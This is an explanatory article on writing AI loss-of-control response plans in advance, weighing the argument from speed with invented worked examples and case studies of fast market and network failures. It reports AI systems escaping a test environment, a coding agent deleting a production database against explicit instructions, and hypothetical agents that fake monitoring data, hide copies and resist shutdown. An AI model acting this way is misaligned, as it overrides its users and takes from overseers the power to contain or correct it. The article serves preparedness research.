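# Response speed as an argument for writing AI loss-of-control plans in advance

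## What an AI loss-of-control plan is

An AI loss-of-control plan is a document that officials and companies agree on before any incident, in case an AI system operates outside human control. It sets out who may make which decisions, who must be told of the incident, and which technical measures are ready for use. Governments keep comparable plans for floods, power failures and cyberattacks, but planning for AI loss of control is recent. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found that most work directly on the subject had appeared within the previous year, and that research had dealt almost entirely with preventing loss of control rather than managing it.

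One reason people give for writing the plan early is that AI systems can act faster than officials can meet, so a government that has decided nothing beforehand may have no time to decide during the event. This is a current concern because in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the think tank CNAS (2026) recounts.

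### Loss of control and its degrees

The definition of loss of control with the broadest backing comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (those that can do many kinds of task) "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

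Bengio and colleagues distinguish loss-of-control scenarios from the everyday case of an AI system producing something its user did not want. They also distinguish active loss of control from the passive kind, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that their own oversight weakens. Active loss of control would require a system that can evade oversight, carry out long plans and block attempts to stop it. Some experts think this is implausible, because they expect that AI will never have these abilities or that monitoring will catch it in time. Others think even human extinction is possible. In February 2026 the review concluded that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

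Other documents define loss of control differently. An older wording, "no clear path to regaining control", still appears in the glossary of the same review and in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It doesn't specify whether control counts as lost when regaining it is possible but ruinously expensive. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a much broader definition, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI testing company Apollo Research, illustrates the difference with a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after its users had explicitly told it to change nothing. The case fits the EU definition because the users failed to direct the system reliably,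 but it doesn't fit the international definition because they easily regained control.

Their own answer is to grade the events. Stix and colleagues went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They compared these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), with economic damage standing in for both. Out of this came three degrees:

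- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, an inflation-adjusted figure that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to mark when a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**: the most severe and permanent outcome, which in practice means human extinction.

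The playbook acknowledges that the boundaries are rough. Its method uses one dollar estimate for both the severity and the persistence of each scenario, so it cannot identify events that are terrible but easy to stop, or mild but very hard to stop. The least costly of the 12 scenarios came to about $30 billion, so none of them falls in the lowest degree, where the wiped database belongs. The vocabulary is still useful. Apollo Research, in its summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), warns that failing to distinguish the degrees invites overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious ones.

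The middle degree matters most for planning. Gruetzemacher uses the two halves of the international definition to argue that responders need a plan when regaining control is extremely costly, but that only work done beforehand could have helped when it is impossible. Smaller cases, in which a system gets past its limits and people regain control at a bearable cost, are loss-of-control incidents. They also matter to planners because a large case may look like a small one at first.

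### Agents and machine speed

An agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools over many steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot answers a question and waits, while an agent asked to fix a program reads the code, edits it, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. It may also create files, use websites or pass part of the job to other agents.

"Machine speed" loosely describes how such systems work. An agent issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, and each round can take seconds or less. Its operator can run many copies of the same model at once, each on its own task, and an agent with access to enough computing hardware could in principle do the same. The copies don't need sleep or breaks. In a modest hypothetical case, a hundred copies each taking ten actions a minute would perform 60,000 actions in an hour. An analyst reading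 that hour's log at five seconds per entry would need more than 83 hours. Gruetzemacher lists a mismatch of this kind among the forms of loss of control, in which groups of agents interact too fast for people to supervise.

The speed of single actions differs from the tempo of an incident, which is how fast it develops from the first sign to irreversible harm. An agent may send a thousand messages in a morning and then wait a week for a reply. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes loss of control as more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. Responders ultimately care about the response window, which is the time between the first detectable sign and the point after which a response no longer prevents the harm. A slow incident can have a short window if the first detectable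 sign comes late.

### The stages of a response

Computer-security teams already follow a standard sequence, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as guidance: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication, recovery, and review. Gruetzemacher found that the proposals for AI follow nearly the same order.

Detection comes first, when a person or a monitoring program notices something odd, such as an unexplained login or computing jobs that nobody ordered. Next is recognition, when someone works out that an AI system is responsible and that the matter is serious. Recognition can come long after detection, because the same login could come from a human intruder, a software fault or an AI agent.

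Containment stops the AI system from acting or spreading further while the cause is still present. It targets what the system needs to run and to affect the world: data centres, networks and electric power, and in extreme scenarios robots and factories. A contained system may still exist, provided it can no longer operate freely. Responders then remove the cause, and Gruetzemacher insists that they do so before anyone relaxes containment, since otherwise they would have to start again. This could be hard if the system works against them, because it might have left dormant copies on other devices or might try to talk people out of deleting it.

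Recovery means restoring both what the incident damaged and what the responders switched off. In the most severe cases, the responders' shutdowns could account for more of the work, because a deliberate nationwide power cut would affect hospitals and life-support equipment.

Some containment measures take effect without a human decision. An automatic stop, often called a circuit breaker, halts activity when a preset condition is met. Stock exchanges use them to suspend trading, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems that work the same way. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic stops for accidental loss of control, where disconnecting the systems involved from each other ends the problem. For an AI system that adapts to the response, he prefers measures that people authorise and escalate gradually.

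### What a plan settles

A plan should first name the person or office entitled to order each measure. Planners use the term "decision rights" for written authority to order a measure, such as a shutdown, without asking higher up. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed legal powers to back such orders. It wants the UK government to have emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, give them orders and, as a last step, limit who can use a model while a crisis lasts, according to a summary in Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. Britain had no AI-specific legislation when the House of Lords Library prepared its briefing for a January 2026 debate.

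A plan also needs contacts, because the company that runs an AI system will often have the evidence while the government has most of the powers. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers notify a government agency of incidents, and that the agency then take part in changing the provider's security and safety procedures. A working plan would add names, telephone numbers and deputies to call if the first contact doesn't answer.

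Technical options are measures that engineers prepare, and preferably test, before they are needed. An example from Gruetzemacher's list is network segmentation, which divides a network into parts that operators can cut off from one another, so that an agent active in one part cannot reach the rest. The plan records who can cut off a part and what else will stop working when they do.

A plan also needs to specify when people should use it. An escalation threshold is a stated condition that obliges them to pass an incident to a higher level or to act. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft revision by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) of the government's 2016 plan for cyberattacks, includes a scale of six levels. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, explains that the scale runs from white, for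 an unconfirmed or insignificant event, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. A level on such a scale becomes an escalation threshold once the plan requires people to act or pass the incident up when it reaches that level.

Without a written plan, responders have to improvise during the event. CISA's staff had to build a response plan in real time in May 2026, after a contractor exposed passwords and cloud keys in a public code repository, even though the agency publishes standard response procedures for other civilian agencies in its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024). The Next Web's *The US agency that defends federal networks* bases its report of the incident on the agency's own account.

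Officials can test a plan, or find out how they would manage without one, in a table-top exercise, where they talk through their decisions in an invented crisis.

### What RAND found missing in 2025

The UK government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how prepared anyone was for AI loss-of-control incidents. The resulting report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), found gaps at nearly every stage.

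Governments and companies had no shared definition of loss of control. RAND defines it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition doesn't require control to be hard to regain, so it covers less severe cases than the 2026 definition does.

Somani and colleagues also found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control, or on which signs best predict it. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Models that anyone can download and modify are even harder to monitor. The third gap was the lack of clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks took no common approach to escalation. The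 study recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers write escalation procedures and train with them regularly.

The 2026 definition of loss of control is more precise, although *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that the literature often leaves "control" undefined. The international review does define it, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that training was not meant to instil, and gradual drift in behaviour. They also proposed warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, at which control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not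 work.

Thresholds have advanced least. The warning levels mostly grade how widespread and serious the evidence is, and their descriptions assign no duties to any office. Other thresholds are defined by damage. The playbook uses a figure of $1.4 billion, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) counts an event as an AI catastrophe if it could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or do billions of dollars' worth of damage. Such figures help to sort events by size, but an official who waits for visible damage has already lost part of the response window. The US government's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine, but in May 2026 *AI Incident Management*, a presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026) from NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was still "sketching the problem space", according to its subtitle.

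## The argument from speed, step by step

The argument from speed is that a government without escalation thresholds, named decision-makers or prepared measures might not have time to settle all of them during an incident. People have made several versions of this argument since 2024, and they mean quite different things by "fast".

### Who makes the argument

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, which examined whether the US federal government could handle time-sensitive threats from AI. They divided the task into three parts: receiving information about a threat, recognizing that it is serious and passing it to senior people, and intervening. For intervention, they asked how much officials had prepared and how much time they would have to react. They recommended formal plans with stated triggers, flowcharts of what to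 do, and contact details for people at AI companies, computing providers and national security agencies.

Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario moves quickly by government standards, though nothing in it happens in minutes. A company hands much of its AI research to an AI system, and a few days to a few months later the system far surpasses the best human scientists. They want the government to use the first 48 hours after the warning signs to halt the system's development, convene experts and secure its weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone who obtained them run a copy. They expect later steps, such as seeking an agreement with China, to take weeks to years.

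Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to international agreements in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They write that decision-makers in a crisis have little time to react and "should not negotiate from scratch". They expect that improvising everything would take too long in an AI crisis, so they recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements, which states draft in calm times and keep ready.

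Part of the argument concerns the speed of politics. A shock can break down resistance to new rules for a while, and then attention moves on. A draft treaty that is ready during that period is useful even if the incident ended weeks earlier. This is a good reason to have a draft, but it isn't evidence of how much time officials would have to stop an AI system.

An opinion article in the US magazine The Progressive (2026) called for legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins, "not after weeks of congressional debate". This compares the speed of an incident with that of a legislature, and almost any emergency develops faster than a legislature can act.

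The most literal version of the argument is about machine speed. An industrial accident usually unfolds over hours or days, but a fault among connected AI systems might spread in minutes. Gruetzemacher accepts that some kinds of loss of control, such as a runaway interaction among agents, could happen faster than people can decide what to do. But he also describes "slow capture", in which institutions come to depend on AI over years and lose the skills and procedures they need to oversee it.

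### The premises and the conclusion

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A serious loss-of-control incident may have a short response window.
2. A government can prevent the harm only if it notices the incident, understands it, orders a measure and carries the measure out before the window closes.
3. Without a pre-written plan, officials must also work out during the incident who may give the order, whom to contact and what is technically possible, and this extra work would make them miss the window.
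4. With a plan, they would finish in time.
5. The plan costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

The conclusion is that the government should write the plan before any incident. A short response window isn't enough to establish this, because the plan must also let officials respond within that window and be worth the resources it takes.

People hold the premise about improvisation in either a strong form, that there will be no time to improvise at all, or a weak form, that officials can improvise but will lose time that matters by doing so.

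The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is evidence against the strong form, because it shows that people can sometimes improvise a successful response within hours, even to something that spreads by itself. WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, and within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. As Wilkinson and colleagues recount, an independent security researcher stopped its spread that same evening by buying a domain name. Private companies led the early response and shared information informally, which may have made the response quicker.

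The WannaCry attack also supports the weak form of the argument. Some hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service switched off their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. The attack cost the health service £92 million. WannaCry also had an unusually simple remedy and could not change its behaviour in response, whereas a capable AI agent might.

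The strong form of the argument also has the problem that a plan still requires people to notice something, telephone one another and give orders. If an incident leaves no time to improvise, it may leave no time to follow a plan either. The claim that AI could act within seconds is therefore a better argument for automatic stops than for a written plan.

### The time budget

The second premise can be stated as a sum. A response prevents the harm only if:

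detection + recognition + authorisation + execution < response window

Response time starts at the first detectable sign. Authorisation begins when recognition ends and lasts until someone with the power to order a measure does so. Execution then lasts until the measure takes effect.

A plan most directly shortens the authorisation step. If a named official already has the authority to decide, nobody has to find out whose job it is or wait for a meeting. Wilkinson and colleagues go further and propose emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation and open international channels, subject to judicial limits and transparency rules.

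Execution also takes less time, provided that engineers have already built and tested the measure. A plan that lists a network disconnection nobody has tried may save only the time needed to think of it.

The effect of advance planning on recognition is less certain. Wasil and colleagues describe a government employee who receives worrying reports about an AI system and doesn't know whom to tell, and a senior official who lacks the background to see why the reports matter and dismisses them. A plan can solve the first problem by giving the employee a number to call. For the second, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want technical staff and executives to agree on warning signs and responses before a system crosses a critical threshold. That would spare them an argument about definitions, though they would still have to agree on the facts.

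The facts may be hard to establish. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, examines whether US officials could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. It points out that a capable system might feed false monitoring data to the company running it, and warns that people may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost.

A written plan helps least with detection, which depends on monitoring tools and on whether anyone is watching. It can require companies to monitor their systems and report what they find, but it cannot enable them to detect signs that are hidden.

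The time available for a response can also run out long before any damage is visible. Gruetzemacher describes a short phase in which a capable AI system has become independent but still runs on hardware that people can identify. Once it has built up spare copies and other resources, containment becomes much harder. Somani and colleagues likewise warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. When a foreign state steals a model's weights, it may already be too late to recover them, so Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on prevention in that scenario.

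Colgan and colleagues give the clearest example of a race between an agent and the people trying to stop it. If the agent can set itself up on other computers faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, cutting the power is unlikely to work. A government could then gain more by slowing the agent's spread, for instance by protecting other computers better, than by taking an hour off its own procedures.

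### A worked example

Suppose an agent has escaped a company's control, and the government wants to disconnect the data centre where it runs. The figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | Hours without a plan | Hours with a plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection | 3 | 3 |
| Recognition | 3 | 3 |
| Authorisation | 10 | 1 |
| Execution | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 8 |

The plan saves nine hours on authorisation, because an official already has the power to give the order and knows whom to call. It saves three hours on execution, because engineers have already prepared the disconnection. Detection and recognition take just as long, which is a cautious assumption because a good plan might speed up recognition too.

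With a response window of 30 minutes, both responses fail because detection alone takes six times that long. Only an automatic stop could act in time, and engineers would have to install it and choose its trigger beforehand. So the fastest case supports preparing in advance, but most of that preparation is engineering.

Even an automatic stop may be a poor fit if the AI system is working against the people responding to it. Gruetzemacher reserves such stops mainly for accidents. He also considers them generally unsuitable for shutting down power or other essential infrastructure on a large scale, because a false alarm would do so much damage. He allows an exception, with extreme trigger conditions, for incidents in which people have already lost the ability to contain the system. Neither a contact list nor an ordinary automatic stop therefore offers much protection in a fast, adversarial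 incident.

With a 12-hour window, the plan changes the outcome, because the planned response finishes four hours early and the improvised one finishes eight hours late.

With a window of 10 days, or 240 hours, both governments succeed. The improvising government has 220 hours left over, which is enough time to make and correct several mistakes.

More generally, having this plan determines whether the harm is prevented only when the window is longer than 8 hours and no longer than 20. That 12-hour range equals the time the plan saves. In a shorter window, even the planned response finishes too late, and in a longer one, an improvised response also finishes in time.

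The band also moves when another stage takes longer. If the agent hides its tracks and recognition takes 15 hours instead of 3, the totals become 32 hours without the plan and 20 with it. The planned response now misses the 12-hour window, although authorisation and execution still take only an hour each. This could happen to a government that practises giving orders quickly but never practises interpreting ambiguous signs.

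The example understates the plan's value by treating harm as all or nothing, whereas many incidents do more damage with every hour. If the agent broke into five new organisations an hour, the planned response would stop it at 40 and the improvised one at 100. The plan would then be useful even in the 10-day case, although it would not determine whether the government succeeded.

### Deciding without knowing the tempo

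An obvious objection is that nobody knows how fast such an incident would move. But governments have to decide whether to prepare before they find out, whatever tests and expert judgement suggest about its speed.

Wasil and colleagues answer that planners should take a plausible threat to national security seriously without waiting for certainty. This is reasonable but incomplete. Many threats are plausible, and a government cannot prepare equally for all of them. The principle gives no guidance on how much to spend, or on what to do if the plan might be the wrong one.

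An expected-value calculation can take account of both. Let *L* be the chance of a serious incident during the period that the plan covers. Let *p* be the chance that the incident's window falls in the middle band, where the plan can make the difference. Let *m* be the chance that the plan misfits the event, *H* the harm that a timely response prevents, *D* the extra damage that a misfitting plan causes, and *C* the cost of writing and maintaining it. Then:

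value of the plan = *L* × [*p* × (1 − *m*) × *H* − *m* × *D*] − *C*

The first term inside the brackets is the benefit when the window is right and the plan fits. The second is the damage from following a bad plan, such as disconnecting a hospital's computers when the agent is somewhere else. For simplicity, the formula assumes misfit is equally likely at every tempo. It also counts no benefit from limiting damage in slow incidents.

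Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a serious incident over ten years is 5%. The probabilities of the 30-minute, 12-hour and 10-day windows are 40%, 20% and 40%, so *p* is 20%. The plan has a 50% chance of not fitting the incident. A timely response would prevent $10 billion of harm, while a plan that doesn't fit would add $500 million. The plan costs $20 million over the decade.

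The expected benefit is then $50 million. Subtracting $12.5 million for the damage from misfit and $20 million for the cost leaves a gain of $17.5 million. The plan is worth having even though there will most likely be no incident and the plan would change the result in only one incident out of ten.

Different assumptions reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Chance of middle window | Chance of misfit | Expected value |
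|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 20% | 50% | +$17.5 million |
| Middle window less likely | 5% | 50% | −$20 million |
| Misfit more likely | 20% | 80% | −$20 million |

With the other figures held constant, the plan breaks even when the chance of a middle window is 13%, or when the chance of misfit is 64%. Uncertainty about how fast an incident would unfold favours planning only if a middle window remains likely enough. Someone confident that any incident would be over in minutes should spend the money on automatic stops instead, and on these figures there is little reason to pay for a faster decision when confident that an incident would take weeks.

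Someone with no idea how long the window will last could treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, so that a window of one to ten minutes is as likely as one of ten to a hundred. If windows can last anywhere from a minute to a year, the chance of one between 8 and 20 hours is only about 7%, and the plan loses about $15 million. If a timely response would prevent $30 billion of harm, roughly the cost of the mildest scenario in Apollo Research's playbook, the same plan gains about $20 million.

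Uncertainty about how fast a loss of control would unfold is a poor reason to do nothing, since there is still some chance that responders would have an amount of time in which a plan would help. Nor does that uncertainty justify adopting a plan regardless of the resources it requires.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend modular agreements, whose parts officials can select and combine to suit the crisis. This should reduce the chance of having a plan that doesn't fit. Escalating gradually would reduce the damage from a poor fit, because the first measures would be small. The 50% in this example is only illustrative, and estimating how often real plans fit poorly would take evidence from other emergencies.

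### Whether the argument needs speed

The worked example gave the improvising government ten hours to authorise a shutdown, which assumes that somebody already has the legal power to order one. The British government lacks the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience study that Burges Salmon summarises.

Suppose the legislature has to create the power during the incident and takes 30 days, also an invented figure. The improvised response now takes 730 hours instead of 20, so it misses the 10-day window it previously met. A government that had passed the law beforehand would still need only 8 hours. Only a government with the plan would now respond in time for any window between 8 hours and about a month.

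For the person with no idea about tempo, this widens the middle band from 7% of the probability to about 34%. Even with only $10 billion of harm at stake, the plan's expected value goes from a loss of about $15 million to a gain of about $53 million. Passing a law may cost more than writing a document, but the government could spend up to about $73 million in total before the benefit disappeared. On these assumptions, the best reason to prepare early is that some parts of a response take months to create, which matters even if AI isn't especially fast.

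Expertise, like legal power, takes time to arrange. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on bringing outside AI experts into the US government during a crisis, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues note that days matter at such times, while federal hiring typically takes months. Security clearances add to the delay. An official with full authority to act may therefore still have nobody who can tell her what the AI system is doing.

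Colgan and colleagues describe a slow incident of this kind. In their scenario, a company adapts a licensed AI model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the resulting agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments from them. The original developer cannot switch it off. Federal and state officials would have time to confer, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither would have a quick, lawful way to cut off the agent's electricity.

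They also observe that people might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. If so, a lack of legal powers does the most harm in moderately serious incidents, where officials still feel bound by the ordinary rules.

However, lawmakers sometimes act quickly. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm about crisis legislation, points out that the US Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue in days. This counts against the assumption that new powers always take a month or more. But the law grew largely out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier, so the example also shows the value of having a text ready.

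A ready text can also help when governments take years to agree. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to phase down a group of industrial chemicals called hydrofluorocarbons. The draft was complete years before governments were willing to adopt it. When they became willing, in 2016, they could move relatively quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues use the amendment as their model for an off-the-shelf agreement.

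The Progressive asked for both draft legislation "on the shelf" and authority established in advance, but these suit incidents of different lengths. A draft bill could be enough for an incident that lasts several weeks. In a 12-hour window, a legislature is unlikely even to assemble, so only powers already in law would be useful.

The COVID-19 pandemic is a warning against assuming that more time will produce a coordinated response. It lasted for years, yet Wilkinson and colleagues call the global response "reactive improvisation". The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. But Wilkinson and colleagues attribute much of the failure to weak international institutions, disputes about the virus's origin and low public trust, and a better document would not have removed those problems.

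Some arguments for planning have little to do with speed. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises an article by Jon Truby, who fears that countries and companies would each respond in their own way. He wants a UN-backed framework with a single authorised channel for communication and containment. Fragmented responses would also be dangerous in a slow incident, because one country could undo another's containment at any point.

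China's emergency system also has a rationale broader than speed. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the country has used one framework for emergencies since the early 2000s, with defined responsibilities and compulsory preparation. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters that require monitoring and prevention. An earthquake strikes in seconds and an epidemic can last for years, so the case for preparing for both cannot depend on emergencies unfolding at one particular speed.

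Speed is still essential to a narrower claim, that a particular official should be able to order a shutdown without asking anyone higher up. If an incident leaves ten days to respond, ministers can meet, hear the evidence and take responsibility for the decision themselves. Delegating the decision saves hours but makes it more likely that one person will misread a false alarm and disconnect services people depend on. That risk is justified only if the time to respond is short, and it would have to be even shorter to justify removing the human decision altogether.

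## Fast failures in markets and networks, and the automatic stops that followed

Failures in stock markets and computer networks have already done damage within minutes. Investigators reconstructed several in enough detail to check whether an advance plan would have helped. Stock exchanges then installed automatic stops, whose performance is also publicly documented, including some bad misfires.

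### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroking firm that handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed on American exchanges. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million through an error in its own software. The market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

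The fault was in an order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight had just installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally had a counter that stopped it when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on, so the eighth server started running it again, without the counter that would have stopped it.

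At 8:01 am, an internal system at Knight began sending automatic e-mails that named the router and the error. Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back.

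Senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account it appeared in collected trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could block orders.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also held the old function, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty.

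Knight's failure is good evidence for the weak form of the argument from speed, that improvising uses up valuable time. The router made about 1,500 trades a second, yet 45 minutes is long enough to make a telephone call and cut a connection. Staff could have followed an instruction to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards without understanding the fault. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, disconnecting after ten minutes would have saved roughly $360 million. The first e-mail came 89 minutes before the first bad trade, but Knight could have used that time only if its plan had also made someone read the e-mails.

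The case also shows how a plan can cover too little. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data in live trading. Knight responded by restricting that one system and adding a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow because it did not address erroneous orders from other systems.

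### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, investigated together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their account at length. The collapse began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading volume rose.

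| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling. |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy the E-mini are down to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic stop pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities go through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price. |

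The five-second pause came from a mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market. The mechanism starts a pause when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price outside a set range, at that time six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. An auction then set a new starting price.

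The five-second pause was too short for any official to decide anything useful. The recovery began directly after it, though one episode cannot establish how much of the recovery the pause caused. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. So the exchange contained the fall without removing its cause or needing anyone to identify it first.

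Stops were less effective for individual shares, which trade on many exchanges at once. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in three large companies, including Procter & Gamble, shortly after 2:45. Their prices kept falling because orders moved to other exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. CME had an interest in pointing to problems outside its own market, but the regulators also reported that many shares were falling after the E-mini had started to recover.

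Trading firms also had their own automatic stops. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, many of the firms that normally buy and sell throughout the day held back when safety thresholds in their systems took effect. With so few of them left, some trades went through at less than a cent and others at $100,000. Each firm had a good reason to protect itself, but by withdrawing together they removed the buyers that everyone else relied on.

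### SQL Slammer, 25 January 2003

Slammer was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, a worm would spread from one machine to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. Slammer slowed down once its own traffic clogged the network, but it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

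*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a fuller account by the same researchers, reports at least 75,000 infected machines. Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency-call centre's data terminals.

Many network operators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. Blocking was unusually easy because every copy of the worm looked the same and used a channel that few important services needed. The blocks reduced the load on the network but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not respond to a threat this fast, and that defences against such worms had to be automatic.

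No contact list or delegated authority would have changed that result, but other preparation could have. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, so owners who had installed it were safe. An automatic filter might also have helped, but Moore and colleagues warned that if the worm had used a channel that ordinary web traffic depends on, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

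An earlier worm, Code Red, searched for victims in the same way in July 2001, but the number of infected machines took 37 minutes to double. At that rate, going from one machine to 75,000 would take about ten hours, which is long enough for people to meet and act. Slammer spread faster because it fitted into a single small packet of data and could be sent without waiting for a reply, whereas Code Red had to wait for an answer from each machine it tried. A planner in 2001 could not have known which kind of worm would come next. This supports the objection that nobody knows in advance how fast an incident will move, but it is also a reason to prepare for several speeds at once, with automatic defences for the fastest case and decision rights for slower ones.

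### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

Regulators responded to the flash crash with more automatic stops. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule requiring all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. Because the rule bound every exchange, orders could no longer be sent to another exchange to avoid a stop. In May 2012 the SEC approved a more refined system, limit up-limit down, which its *Investor Bulletin* describes.

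In *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the New York Stock Exchange, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) describe the price bands that limit trading in each share. A share may not trade outside a band around its average price over the last five minutes. For large companies' shares priced above $3, the band in 2015 was 5% on either side. It doubled to 10% in the first 15 minutes and the last 25 minutes of the trading day, when prices normally move more. If the price stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stopped on every exchange for at least five minutes.

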